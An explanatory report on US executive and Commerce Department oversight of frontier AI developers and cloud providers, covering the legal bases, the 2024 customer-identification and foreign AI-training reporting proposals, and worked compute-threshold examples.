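# US executive oversight of frontier AI models and reporting on cloud computing

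## Which powers does the President have over AI developers and cloud providers?

US presidents and the Commerce Department have used orders, rules, letters and agreements to try to learn who is building the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, and who rents the computers that train them. These efforts began in January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, with an order about foreign hackers renting American servers. In 2023, Joe Biden issued an order requiring reports from AI developers. Commerce then proposed two sets of reporting rules but finalized neither, and issued an export rule that it abandoned four months later. Since June 2026, the second Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary testing and promises, except for a private letter that abruptly restricted two models made by Anthropic.

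Congress has not written a statute specifically for overseeing AI developers or cloud providers, so presidents have relied on older laws made for wartime production, sanctions and weapons exports. This is why the rules on cloud computing concern foreigners, and why a duty to report safety tests became part of a survey of the defense industry.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that the power exists, as *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains. By custom, the White House budget office collects comments on a draft from the agencies concerned, then the Justice Department checks its legality, and then the draft goes to the President. Presidents have skipped these steps for important orders, without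 legal consequence.

An executive order has the force of law only when it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. The President usually has the authority to direct federal agencies, since they work for him. He can tell the Commerce Department to draft a rule, or tell the whole government what to buy. In July 2025, for instance, Trump directed agencies to purchase only language models that meet certain "unbiased AI principles", one of several AI orders that the law firm McDermott describes in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers that want federal contracts have a reason to comply, but others can ignore the order.

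The President cannot make a private developer hand over its test results by executive order alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's framework from that case, under which a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The legal force of an order demanding reports from AI companies therefore depends largely on the statute behind it, and lawyers will argue over whether that statute covers the reports.

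Executive orders are also easy to undo, because any later President can revoke them. Biden's 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months, from October 30, 2023 to January 20, 2025.

### From an order to a binding rule

Most of the orders on AI and cloud computing put few duties directly on companies. They instruct an agency, usually Commerce, to write a regulation, which is usually a slow process. The agency drafts the text, the White House budget office reviews it if it is significant, and the agency publishes it as a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least thirty days later. Only the final rule is binding, so a cloud company that ignored Commerce's 2024 proposal on foreign customers broke no law.

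These steps come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and lets people sue agencies that skip required steps. The Supreme Court has held that the President's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Act. Richards notes that this gives a President limited protection in practice, because a company can sue the agency that carries out the order. Agencies can avoid the wait by issuing an "interim final" rule, which takes legal effect before they collect comments. Export controls are largely exempt from the Act.

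### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the President direct private industry for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President require companies to fill government contracts first, Title III lets the President use loans and purchases to expand supply, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers. The AI reporting rules drew on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Since 2003, section 705 has expressly covered studies of how well American industry could support the national defense. The government must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. It must keep confidential answers secret unless the President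 finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is more serious. A court can also order someone to obey a subpoena and punish them if they refuse. Section 705 does not let the President stop a training run or delay a release.

The Act also needs repeated renewal. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended it again, to December 11, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that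 would renew the Act until 2031, but by mid-August the bill had no companion in the Senate. It is unclear how much a lapse would affect AI reporting. Section 705 states that its powers can be used for two years after the Act ends. However, the 2026 update of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not include section 705 in its short list of provisions that never expire, and it is hard to see how the powers could remain in force after the section granting them expires.

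### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the usual basis for American sanctions. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, describe it as giving the President broad authority over economic transactions once he has declared a national emergency. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President may then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise" (U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*). A server that a foreign customer rents from an American company fits that description reasonably well, but a model that an American company trains for itself in its own data center, with no foreigner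 involved, does not. This is the main reason the cloud measures are about foreign customers.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that courts should not read such consequential powers into vague wording, even in an emergency statute. A cloud company challenging an identity-check rule would certainly quote those three justices, but it would probably have a harder case than the importers did. IEEPA's text includes both "investigate" and "regulate", and checking who a foreign customer is looks much more like investigating than taxing. A levy on foreign cloud accounts would be highly vulnerable to a legal challenge.

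### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the strongest of the three statutes and has no expiry date. It lets the government require a license to send listed goods, software or technology out of the country, and Commerce can vary the requirement by destination, buyer and intended use. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Commerce can also bypass the published lists and tell a single company by letter that a stated activity now needs a license. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. Because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the letter needs no public notice or comment period, and the company has few grounds to challenge it in court. Willful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals,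 up to twenty years in prison, the same maximums as under IEEPA.

None of the three laws, IEEPA, export law and Section 705, gives the President a general power to approve or refuse the release of an AI model inside the United States. Trump did not claim such a power in his June 2026 order on frontier models, which, as McDermott points out, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. If an American company trained a model on its own machines and offered it only to Americans, IEEPA would not apply because no foreign interest would be involved, and export law would not apply as long as nothing reached a foreign person. Section 705 would apply, but only to get information. Hardly any frontier company fits this example, however. Frontier companies employ foreign engineers and sell to foreign customers, so export law can reach them through their staff and users.

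### Who does the work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It decides license applications and investigates violations. It also conducts industry surveys under the Defense Production Act, which is why it wrote the reporting rules for AI developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. CAISI tests AI models with the developers' consent and has no power to compel anyone. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to get access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements did not provide for public transparency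 about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, mostly in secret. The June 2026 order brought it into AI testing. The Congressional Research Service lists it as the lead agency for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The order calls a model that passes the benchmark's threshold a "covered frontier model". These are the systems the government most wants to see early.

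The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for protecting civilian networks. It can issue binding cybersecurity directives to other federal agencies, but not to AI companies. For hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure, it mostly provides advice and tools. Under the June 2026 order, CISA helps the NSA with the benchmark and helps spread AI tools for defense.

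### Compute, weights and rented machines

Several of these instruments apply only above a certain amount of training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 16.7 trillion training tokens (1.67 × 10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or 10^26, operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only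 those count in the calculation. Whether such a total identifies the dangerous models is disputed.

A run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 data-center chips busy for about three months, assuming each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and in practice manages 40% of that. Compute is appealing as something for a government to count in large part because companies know when they own or rent out a cluster of that size.

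The training run produces the model's weights, which are the final values of all those parameters. A file of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer's knowledge and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Commerce can count crates of chips at a port, but it can't do the same for weights sent over the internet. Imposing a license requirement after a theft would not recover the stolen copy.

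A developer that does not own enough chips can rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers run their own software on processors, storage and networks rented over the internet. With a finished chatbot, by contrast, the company that runs the chatbot also controls the model. An IaaS provider knows which account pays, how many chips it uses and for how long. The provider does not usually look at what the customer computes, and it may know little about who is behind the account, especially if the customer buys through a reseller.

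### The instruments, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Instrument | Main legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2021 | The 2021 cloud order (Executive Order 13984), on foreign users of US cloud services | IEEPA | In force as an instruction to Commerce; no final rule binds cloud companies |
| October 30, 2023 | The 2023 order (Executive Order 14110), on reports from AI developers | Defense Production Act; IEEPA for its cloud provisions | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
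| January 29, 2024 | The 2024 cloud proposal, on foreign customers and foreign AI training | IEEPA | Proposed; never final |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | None; by consent | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | The 2024 developer proposal, on regular reports from developers and owners of large clusters | Defense Production Act | Proposed; never final |
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule, on exports of advanced chips and model weights | Export Control Reform Act | Issued as a binding rule; Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 |
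| June 2, 2026 | The June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409), on review of frontier models before release | The President's authority over agencies | In force for agencies; voluntary for companies |
| June 12, 2026 | The June 2026 directive, on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Export Control Reform Act | Binding on Anthropic when issued |
| September 29, 2026 | The September 2026 accord between the President and six companies | None; by consent | Voluntary |

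## Why would cloud companies have to identify their foreign customers?

A hacker abroad who wants to attack an American company has good reason to rent an American server first. The attack then appears to come from inside the United States, so it attracts less suspicion, and US intelligence agencies face much tighter limits on surveillance there. A small virtual server costs a few dollars and takes minutes to set up, so the hacker can rent one under a false name, use it and abandon it before investigators obtain the account records. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes this routine in *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*. Criminals also buy and sell stolen logins for cloud accounts, often dormant ones whose owners are unlikely to notice.

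Resellers, which rent capacity from a large cloud company and rent it out to their own customers, make the hacker harder to find. If the reseller is abroad and keeps no records, a subpoena to the American cloud company may produce only the reseller's name. O'Brien (2021), then Trump's national security adviser, called the whole arrangement a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" on the day Trump signed the 2021 cloud order.

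### From sanctions to customer checks

The 2021 cloud order is based on an emergency that Barack Obama declared on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694. Obama's order let the Treasury freeze the American assets of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad, and he widened it in December 2016, after Russian interference in that year's election. But the Treasury has to know who the attackers are to freeze their assets, and rented servers make them hard to identify.

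Trump's order of January 19, 2021 relied on the same emergency to regulate cloud servers. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and rules allowing Commerce to bar or restrict particular foreign accounts. Commerce had six months to develop the rules, according to *Executive order seeks to prevent use of IaaS cloud services* (Edwards, 2021). Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021, received 21, and did not publish its proposal until January 2024. By then, Biden's 2023 order had also told Commerce to cover foreign resellers and to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models.

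Two orders in 2025 changed the sanctions but left the cloud order in place. Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. It rewrote the list of acts for which the Treasury can freeze assets, including ransomware attacks, attempts to break into American or allied computers, and tampering with elections (Federal Register, 2025). The Treasury can also sanction the leaders and board members of a group that does these things.

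On June 6, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in the main sanctions clauses (*Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). The aim was to stop officials from using the sanctions against political rivals, according to Jackson's *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers* (2025). The change probably made little practical difference, since the Congressional Research Service (2025) found no cases of cyber sanctions against a domestic person. Trump's order also deleted a section of Biden's order that promoted digital identity documents, such as driver's licenses held on a phone. That section was mostly about public benefits, but it also called for federal guidance on checking identities remotely, which cloud companies could have used.

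### Signing up under the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's cloud proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), never became binding, but it shows in detail how Commerce meant to carry out the 2021 order. It defines infrastructure as a service broadly, as any service, including free trials, that offers processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". Commerce also meant to include content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another computer. It excluded domain name registration.

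Any US person offering such a service, including an American reseller, would count as a provider. Foreign branches of American companies would also count, but their foreign subsidiaries would not. A foreign customer is one who is not a US person, and US persons are citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A French student would therefore count as a US person while in Boston but as a foreign customer after returning to Paris.

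Imagine a small company called Pellworth Data, registered in Cyprus, that wants to rent forty virtual servers from a cloud company in Virginia. Its director, Tomas Verrin, owns 70% of it and a silent partner owns the other 30%. Before opening the account, the cloud company would have to collect:

- Pellworth's name and business address, and the places from which it will use the servers
- its means of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
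- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it logs in, with the date and time of each login

Commerce decided against requiring national identification numbers because comments on its 2021 notice persuaded it that checking them was unnecessary and would be too burdensome.

The cloud company would also need to identify Pellworth's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who has "substantial control" of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Verrin and his partner both qualify. If five partners each owned 20%, none would qualify by ownership, and the cloud company would have to work out who had substantial control. In theory, registering Pellworth in Delaware would not exempt it from the checks, because an account is exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons.

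Next, the cloud company would have to verify what Pellworth told it, following a written customer identification program tailored to the company's size, services and risks. The program could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it gave the company a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The program would also have to include rules for failed checks, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use while the checks continue, when to close the account, and how to help honest customers who can't pass.

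The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce wanted this period so that investigators could still get the records if they later suspected an attack.

### Resellers, certificates and a way out

If Pellworth began renting its forty servers to others, it would become a foreign reseller and would need its own customer identification program. Commerce cannot easily inspect a company in Cyprus, so the proposal makes the cloud company in Virginia responsible for ensuring that the program exists and works. The cloud company would have to give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that Pellworth was not checking customers, or was making no honest effort to prevent attacks, it would have to take steps to close Pellworth's account. Once it knew that Pellworth had not fixed the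 problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Every year, each provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its customer identification program. The provider would describe how it verifies customers and detects attacks, state how many customers it has, and list all its foreign resellers. It would also report how many accounts belonged to foreign customers it could not verify, and when it would close those accounts. A new provider would have to file its first certification before opening an account for any foreign customer. Commerce could inspect providers it considered risky and request audits.

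Providers could get an exemption from most of these requirements by persuading Commerce that they had a good program for deterring abuse, based on monitoring account activity. The provider would list warning signs, such as unusual activity or a tip from the police, watch for them and respond, for example by suspending the account. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared threat data with other companies through a consortium and voluntarily helped investigators. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training by foreign customers.

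### How Commerce could ban a customer

Pellworth's tenants now use its servers to break into several American hospitals. Commerce could open an investigation on its own or after a referral from another agency or a cloud company. It could then impose one of two "special measures", each requiring a different finding.

To act against Pellworth alone, Commerce would need reasonable grounds to conclude that the company had "established a pattern of conduct" of obtaining American cloud services for attacks, or of supplying them to attackers. One malicious customer would probably not be enough. Commerce would consider how far attackers relied on Pellworth, how much of its business was legitimate, and whether a milder step would work. It could then forbid all American providers from serving Pellworth, or allow it only on certain conditions.

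Before restricting foreign customers throughout Cyprus, Commerce would have to find that "any significant number" of foreign persons there were obtaining American cloud services for attacks or supplying them to attackers. The proposal doesn't specify a number. Commerce would consider how many attacks come from the country and whether its authorities help American investigators get evidence. A ban would affect every Cypriot bank and hospital that rents American servers, so Commerce would also have to weigh the harm to legitimate business and to the American providers.

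The proposal contradicts itself on when a ban would start. According to its introduction, the ban would start 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation gives providers at least 180 days before they must act. Even 30 days is a long time for someone who can set up a new server in minutes. The ban would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

The penalties would apply mainly to the cloud companies. For each violation, Commerce could impose a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations would carry the criminal penalties of IEEPA, the emergency law behind the proposal. Failing to maintain a customer identification program would be a violation, so a company could be fined even if none of its customers had attacked anyone.

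### What Commerce expected the checks to cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's 2020 figures, although Commerce thought most of them do not resell cloud services. The estimated total cost to industry was between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range that seems too wide to have informed any decision.

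The identity checks alone account for about $72 million of the upper figure. Commerce assumed that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, worth about $39, and that each firm would open at most 1,000 accounts a year that needed one:

1,837 firms × 1,000 accounts × $39 ≈ $72 million

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and domain companies, argued that these numbers were far too low. It pointed out that the Census category closest to Commerce's definition contains more than 17,000 firms. It also cited a 2022 survey in which banks said one customer review costs $500 to $4,500 and takes 31 to 210 days. At $500 a check, the same 1.8 million checks would cost over $900 million.

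The bank figures are probably a poor guide to most cloud accounts. A review that takes at least a month sounds like one for a corporate client with complicated ownership, and no cloud company would make a student wait that long for a single server. Pellworth, with its silent partner, would be closer to that kind of client. The estimate from one of the coalition's members is more worrying. The member thought a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program, while Commerce's upper total works out to about $93,000 per firm.

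Commerce estimated the government's cost at $409,200, roughly enough to pay two full-time employees. But the formula it printed beside that figure, in which two people each spend ten hours on each of 500 filings, gives just over $1 million. Commerce did not quantify the benefits because it lacked the data.

### Would the checks stop hackers?

The most obvious objection is that hackers are good at posing as other people. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology predicted that attackers would pay Americans to open accounts for them, or invent American identities and sign up from American internet addresses. A customer who passes for an American gets less scrutiny than an honest foreigner, which could give the provider a false sense of security. The institute thought the checks would be a "mere inconvenience"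 to skilled hackers working for governments.

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a presidential advisory committee of industry executives, had already come to a similar conclusion in September 2023. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* says the committee found that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and would probably do more harm than good. One reason was that demand for stolen identities would grow. The committee's view deserves some weight, but it also had little data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which relied heavily on the committee's report, quotes its admission that nobody had briefed it on "any rigorous studies" of how to tell domestic abusers from foreign ones.

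Banks have done similar checks for decades, but their experience doesn't settle whether the checks work. In the survey that the coalition cites, 97% of banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on them, which is a measure of effort and not of how much crime the checks prevent. The coalition argues that neither Commerce nor the advisory committee found evidence that banking is a useful model. There is also reason to expect the checks to work better in banking than in cloud computing. A suspicious bank can freeze money that a launderer usually wants back, while a hacker who loses a rented server loses only a few dollars and some time.

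The best reply to these objections is that an identity check can be useful even if it stops no one at sign-up. A hacker with a stolen passport still has to pay and log in, and the records of this might connect the account to others. But cloud companies already hold some of this information. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers normally require an email address and a means of payment. The rule would therefore have added the most information where providers or resellers keep almost none, and the duties on foreign resellers look like the most useful part of the proposal.

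Many critics preferred the abuse-deterrence program because it could detect an attack in progress even if the customer had used a stolen passport. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted Commerce to make it the normal route, with identity checks as the fallback. It asked Commerce to pause the one-year deadline for identity checks while a provider built its program, to publish minimum standards, and to let providers fix problems before losing an exemption. Several trade associations also favored this route in a joint letter, according to SIIA (2024), a software industry group. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition liked the idea but thought the proposed version was too vague. It pointed out that one of the listed warning signs was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider would see only if it was already collecting such evidence.

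### Privacy and customers who leave

To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to ask all of them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group that supported the proposal's goal, warned that Americans might have to show a passport or a green card to rent a server. It argued that a driver's license would not be enough because foreign visitors can get one. The group overlooked part of the proposed definition, which counts anyone located in the United States as a US person. A license with an American address would be decent evidence that a customer is in the country, although it can't show where the customer is today.

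The center's worry about what happens to the documents afterwards is harder to dismiss. Companies that expect an audit would want to keep copies, and a store of passports, card numbers and login histories would attract hackers. Companies would keep foreign customers' records for at least two years after the customers left, which the center thought would conflict with European rules on deleting personal data that a company no longer uses. Commerce answered that European law either did not protect the information or contained a suitable exception, but it did not say which. The center suggested that providers destroy an American's documents promptly after verifying the person's status. Commerce had asked for comments on deletion standards, so it may have been open to this.

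The breadth of the definition made the privacy problem worse. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) read it as covering almost any cloud service. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that it would reach blogs, photo storage and virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic and help dissidents get around censorship. A dissident abroad would have to hand over a name and address as a foreign customer. Some commenters wanted an even broader rule. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association wanted it to cover advertising services and payment processors, presumably because the records would help it find pirates.

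Several commenters predicted that honest customers who dislike the checks would move to European or Asian cloud companies. American companies could keep some of this business through foreign subsidiaries that run their own servers, because the proposal would not count them as US providers. A subsidiary that resold its parent's servers would have to check its customers like any other foreign reseller.

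The coalition objected that hackers could leave too, for foreign providers that may refuse to help American investigators. But a hacker on a foreign server no longer appears to be in the United States, and American intelligence agencies have more freedom to watch that server. The move might therefore hinder the FBI but help the National Security Agency. No commenter tried to work out which effect would be larger.

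### How far do emergency powers reach?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce was going beyond the foreign dealings that IEEPA covers, because providers would have to collect information about Americans renting servers from other Americans. Commerce could reply that its power to investigate foreign interests would be nearly useless if companies did not have to find out which customers were foreign. American companies already screen domestic customers against sanctions lists issued under IEEPA. A court would probably accept a simple question about nationality and location more readily than a demand for every American customer's passport.

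The coalition also pointed to a clause in IEEPA that stops the President from regulating the exchange of "information or informational materials" across borders, even indirectly. In December 2020, a federal court in Washington relied partly on that clause when it blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Raw processing power does not look much like informational material. Content delivery networks and proxy services, which Commerce had specifically included in the rule, would have a stronger claim to this protection because their business is carrying information. Limiting the rule to rented servers and processors would have removed much of this legal risk, along with many of the complaints about cost and privacy.

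## What would cloud companies report about foreign AI training?

A foreign company could give its real name, pass every identity check and rent thousands of American chips to train a model that later helps hackers. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal therefore also included a duty, in section 7.308, for the cloud company supplying the chips to report such training. The duty never took effect.

The reporting requirement came from section 4.2(c) of Biden's 2023 order, which relied on the same national emergency over hacking as the 2021 cloud order. The 2023 order gave Commerce 90 days to propose a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2023). Each report would have to at least identify the foreign person and disclose that a training run existed. Commerce published its proposal on the 91st day, whereas it had taken three years to propose the identity checks required by the 2021 order.

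### Which models would count

The order applied to large AI models whose "potential capabilities" could aid "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The draft regulation, reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, divides this criterion into a technical condition and a capability condition.

To meet the technical condition, a model must share the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". The 2023 order uses "dual-use foundation model" to mean a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

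To meet the capability condition, a model must be able to help with some part of a cyberattack. The draft's examples include finding software flaws, choosing targets, spreading disinformation and "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access. This condition would exclude very few large language models, since any competent chatbot can write a convincing fake email from a bank. A cloud company can't test a model that its customer hasn't trained yet.

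The technical condition would therefore largely determine what companies had to report, but Commerce did not finish defining it. It planned to publish the details later in "interpretive rules" and update them as technology changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested the rules might include a threshold for training compute but did not propose a number. It also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

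This approach carried some legal risk. Agencies can usually issue interpretive rules without asking for comments because those rules only explain existing duties. But Commerce said its technical conditions would be binding, and a number that determines who must file a report seems to create a new duty. A cloud company could have argued that Commerce had to propose the number and take comments on it first.

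### The order's temporary test

Until Commerce chose its own conditions, the 2023 order supplied a temporary test with two requirements:

- the model needs more than 10^26 operations to train
- the training takes place on a cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

Imagine that Skarvik Labs, a Norwegian AI company, rents 32,000 H100 chips from an American cloud company. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that went on sale in 2022. Each one does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so the whole cluster does:

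32,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.28 × 10^19 operations per second

At that speed, Skarvik reaches 10^26 operations in about 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days. If it trains for a few more days, it meets the first requirement.

Whether it meets the second depends on how one measures the cluster's theoretical maximum. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. At that speed, the cluster's maximum is 3.2 × 10^19, less than a third of the threshold, and the cloud company has nothing to report. But Nvidia also advertises a speed about four times higher, using 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips some zeros in a calculation. At that speed, the maximum is nearly 1.3 × 10^20, which is above the threshold. The order doesn't specify which speed to use.

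Requiring both conditions also lets customers avoid a report by training more slowly on fewer chips. On the 16-bit measure, a customer would need about 100,000 H100s to meet the cluster requirement, and could finish the same training in 29 days. Skarvik could use a third as many chips, take two more months, and train an equally capable model without triggering a report. It is hard to see why Commerce should be less concerned about the slower run.

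The proposal also left unclear how to treat fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning falls under the proposal's definition of training, "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Suppose Skarvik downloads a model with published weights that took more than 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it on eight rented chips over a weekend. This small job could require a report if Commerce counted the original training. If Commerce counted only the new operations, a company could adapt a powerful model for hacking without anyone reporting it. Commerce would have had to choose between these readings in its interpretive rules.

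### What would trigger a report

A cloud company would have to report once it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce borrowed this term from its export rules, where it includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. A company also has knowledge if it deliberately avoids finding out, which Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) calls "willful blindness". If Skarvik's contract described a model above the threshold, the cloud company could not avoid reporting by leaving the attachment unopened.

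Commerce went further in one place in the proposal's introduction, writing that failing to report a transaction would be a violation if the provider "knows or should know" of it. "Should know" normally covers careless companies as well as willfully blind ones. Together, the two passages leave unclear whether a cloud company would have to investigate its large customers or only take notice of what it learned about them.

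The proposal defines a covered transaction broadly, as one that "results or could result" in a foreign person training such a model. Commerce gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model that meets the technical conditions on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
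- An American company trains a model for a foreign client. The model is too small to count at first, but the plans change or the model proves more capable than expected, and the transaction becomes covered partway through.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines that it keeps in another firm's building. The American company has to report, and the owner of the building does not.

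The provider would have 15 calendar days to report, but the draft rule gives two starting dates, when the transaction occurs and when the provider or its reseller knows it has occurred. If the earlier date counts, a provider could miss the deadline before it knew about the transaction. "Transaction" also includes proposed deals, so Skarvik's draft contract might start the clock months before training began. Commerce probably wanted early notice, since providers would have to report the "anticipated" start and completion dates.

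### What the report would contain

The first half of the report would identify the customer. It would repeat much of the information from the identity checks and add the place from which the training request came. The second half would describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- the customer's training practices, including, as far as one can tell from a garbled phrase in the draft, the type of AI chip
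- the security measures protecting the model's weights
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or caused other major damage

The draft doesn't specify whether the last two items concern the cloud company, the customer or both. The cloud company knows how it protects its own storage, but it would have to ask Skarvik whether an employee had ever stolen a model. It would also have to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete", which would be hard to do for the parts about Skarvik's history.

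The report would not have to include the training data, the model's purpose or the results of any safety tests. For example, Commerce would learn that a Norwegian company was training a large model, but not whether it was a coding assistant or a hacking tool. Commerce could then ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer. A provider that discovered an error in a report would have 15 days to correct it.

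Section 7.308 does not require the customer to wait for Commerce's approval or let Commerce stop the training. Commerce could use the proposal's special measures to cut off a foreign customer, but only after finding evidence of cyberattacks.

### Training through a reseller

If Skarvik rented its chips from a foreign reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to report to the American cloud company, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. If the reseller discovers on day 40 that Skarvik's model counts, it has until day 55 to report, but the American company's deadline passed on day 30.

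The American company would also have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers reported. If it found signs that a reseller had not, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for evidence that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the American company would have to suspend the reseller's service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. A suspension would cut off everyone who rented through that reseller, including any customers who had nothing to do with the unreported training.

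### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a training run from the bill and the contract, without reading the customer's code or data. Skarvik's 32,000 chips, running day and night for 90 days, would use about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $138 million even at $2 per chip-hour. That is too much to charge to a stolen credit card, so Skarvik would negotiate a contract well in advance. The cloud company would then know the number and type of chips and the dates before training started.

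A provider can also use the bill to calculate an upper limit on the training compute. At each chip's 16-bit maximum of 10^15 operations per second, 69 million chip-hours allow about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The real total depends on how efficiently Skarvik uses the chips. At 40% of the maximum it is 10^26, and at 20% it is 5 × 10^25, for the same bill. A provider that sees only the bill can tell that a customer might have crossed the threshold, but often can't tell whether it did.

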